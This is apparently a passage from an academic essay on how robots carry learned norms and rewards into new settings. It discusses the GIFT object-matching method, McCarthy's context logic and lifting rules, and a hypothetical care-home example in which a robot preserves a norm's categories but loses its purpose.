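Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, let a language model choose the links. In their example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The next class needs molding clay. A reward function that the robot learned from the paintbrush could give the clay almost any score, because no demonstration included it. GIFT gets round this as follows:

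1. The robot learns a reward function from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, and doesn't change it afterwards.
2. A language model compares the demonstrations with movements the person didn't choose, such as the shortest path. It suggests three possible motives, starting with the likeliest, and describes them in terms of kinds of object. "Pack art supplies" would be a good answer, and "pack the paintbrush" would be too specific.
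3. The model turns the motives into yes-or-no questions for grouping objects, such as whether something is an art supply.
4. In a new scene, the model matches each unfamiliar object to a familiar one that plays the same part, or labels it a "distractor". The clay becomes a paintbrush, and a toothbrush becomes a distractor.
5. The robot scores each possible movement as if the new objects were the familiar ones.

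If $f$ is the matching, $\hat\omega$ the inferred motive and $R_\theta$ the learned reward function, the score of a new movement $\xi'$ is

$$\tilde R_\theta(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big) .$$

The person's motive determines what counts as similar, much as a stated reason does. If the person had been setting aside painting supplies, watercolours would match the paintbrush and the clay would be a distractor.

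Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using GPT-4o as the language model. The robot arm had to carry a mug safely, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack and put things in a drawer. Each method predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. The other methods matched objects by their appearance, by the words that described them, or by prompting the language model without stating a motive. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two.

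A second test evaluated the matching itself on objects chosen to cause confusion. A broomstick looks like a paintbrush, the word "toothbrush" sounds like "paintbrush", and a paper ring resembles a diamond ring in both appearance and name. GIFT made fewer mistakes overall on such objects than the methods based on appearance and words, even when the experimenters used the correct answers to set those methods' similarity cut-offs.

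The last test used a real seven-joint Franka arm on the backpack and drawer tasks. The language model inferred the motives from three pairs of movements. The robot then scored sets of four possible movements, each with a different new object, and converted the scores into probabilities. It favoured packing the clay when the motive was art supplies and storing an iPhone when the motive was valuables. This is encouraging, but choosing among four movements is much easier than working in a new house. The experimenters also described the objects to the robot in words, so it didn't have to tell a paper ring from a diamond one by sight.

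Amin and colleagues also give a limit on how far the matching can distort a score. If $K_t$ is the similarity between the new scene at time $t$ and its familiar match, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls, then

$$\big|\tilde R_\theta(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) - R_\theta(\xi')\big| \;\le\; L \sum_t (1 - K_t) .$$

This offers less protection than it seems. The similarity depends on the inferred motive, so if the motive is wrong, a bad match can still have $K_t = 1$. The formula also compares the new score with what the learned reward function would have given the unfamiliar scene directly, and GIFT was designed because those scores are unreliable. A small difference therefore doesn't mean the robot is doing what the person wanted. Amin and colleagues offer the formula mainly as intuition, since their matching uses only the values 0 and 1.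 They also acknowledge that the language model may infer a motive that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when uncertain.

### McCarthy's contexts and lifting rules

*Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993) presents a logic that makes it easier to see what these systems have to supply. Its basic formula, $\text{ist}(c,p)$, means that the statement $p$ is true in the context $c$. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, while "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of American legal history. Separate *lifting rules* specify what follows in one context from what is true in another.

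McCarthy and Saša Buvač give a practical example in a chapter of *Computing Natural Language* (Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl, 1998). General Electric's database lists a jet engine at $3,600,000, and the US Navy wants to record the price in its own database. But "price" means the engine alone to General Electric, while to the Navy it includes spare parts and a warranty. The lifting rule is

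$$\text{price}_{\text{Navy}}(x) = \text{price}_{\text{GE}}(x) + \text{price}_{\text{GE}}(\text{spares}) + \text{price}_{\text{GE}}(\text{warranty}) .$$

With fan blades at $5,000 and a warranty at $6,000, the Navy should record $3,611,000. Copying the figure across because both databases have a "price" column would give the wrong number. A program couldn't work out the rule from the two databases either, because the Navy's list of assumed spare parts is probably in a manual.

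A grounding, an activation function and a GIFT matching all do the work of lifting rules:

| | What links the settings | Where the links come from | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomic and colleagues | a grounding for roles, actions and objects | an engineer | that agents can carry out their duties and each role has the right number of agents |
| Guo and colleagues | an activation function for norms | demonstrations | that the robot's choices fit the demonstrations |
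| Amin and colleagues | a matching of new objects to familiar ones | a language model | that the match is the most common answer in ten attempts |

McCarthy's rules also leave room for exceptions. If $c_1$ is a special case of $c_2$, then

$$\text{ist}(c_2,p) \wedge \neg\,\text{ab}(p,c_1,c_2) \;\rightarrow\; \text{ist}(c_1,p),$$

where "ab" means that the case is abnormal. For example, "pay before you leave with the goods" carries over from shops in general to a market stall unless something is unusual, such as a plate of free samples. Someone still has to say what counts as abnormal. GIFT's "distractor" label does this for single objects. Guo and colleagues' activation function can do it for a whole norm, by giving the norm little or no weight, but only if the recorded state and context show what is unusual. Tomic and colleagues leave it to the engineer, who can decide not to use a policy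 in a given domain at all. Deane and Ray, in *Symplex*, describe a system that learns norms as logical constraints with exceptions, which is closer to the form of McCarthy's rule.

### When the categories match but the purpose is missing

Suppose Robin sells snacks from a shelf in the office kitchen, and anyone who takes one puts a euro in the jar beside the shelf. The kitchen robot has learned to do this when it fetches snacks for people. Its owners then send it to the care home, where a shelf holds a box of biscuits that a resident's daughter brought, next to a charity collection tin.

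The robot links "goods" to the biscuits, "place for paying" to the tin and "pay" to dropping in a coin. Each link preserves the category, since biscuits are snacks and a collecting tin is a container for coins. The grounding is also admissible, because the robot can pick up biscuits and drop coins. If it puts a euro in the tin and takes the biscuits, it fulfils every norm of the institution and earns the full reward, even though the resident has lost the biscuits and the money has gone to charity.

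Guo and colleagues' method could make the same mistake. Unless the context records whose food it is and whether it is for sale, the activation function would weight the payment norm equally in both rooms. With GIFT, the outcome depends on the motive the language model infers, and everything the robot saw in the office fits two motives. If the inferred motive is "put money in a container before taking food", GIFT would match the tin to the jar. If it is "pay the person who is selling the food", GIFT should treat the tin as a distractor.

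A lifting rule that preserved the purpose would say what has to be true in any setting $c$ for someone to have paid for an item $x$ from a seller $p$:

$$\text{ist}\big(c,\ \text{sells}(p,x) \wedge \text{receives}(p,\text{price}(x))\big) \;\rightarrow\; \text{ist}\big(c,\ \text{paidFor}(x)\big) .$$

If this is the only way to pay, dropping a coin in the tin doesn't count as paying, because the resident isn't selling the biscuits. But to use the rule, the robot has to know who is selling what, and it can't see that by looking at the shelf. Similarly, the Navy's database doesn't show which spare parts the Navy expects.

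None of the three papers measures this kind of mistake. Tomic and colleagues count a run as successful if the robot completes the pattern, so the factory yard counts as a success even though nobody there gets paid. Guo and colleagues never move their robot to a new setting. GIFT's test with confusing objects comes closest, but it counts a match as correct if the object is in the intended category, so an easel would be a correct match for "art supplies" even if it belonged to another student.

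Two tests of language models don't fill the gap either. NormGym moves norms from a café to places such as a bank, but its norms are arbitrary, so they have no purpose that the new place could lack. Jin and colleagues' cases about cannonballing separate a rule's category from its purpose, for instance when there is no art class for the noise to disturb. But in these written stories the pool is always called a pool, so the model never has to decide what counts as one. A test for robots could pair each setting with another that contains the same kinds of object but where the norm would serve no purpose, as with Robin's shelf and the resident's biscuits. It could then count how often the robot treats the two alike.
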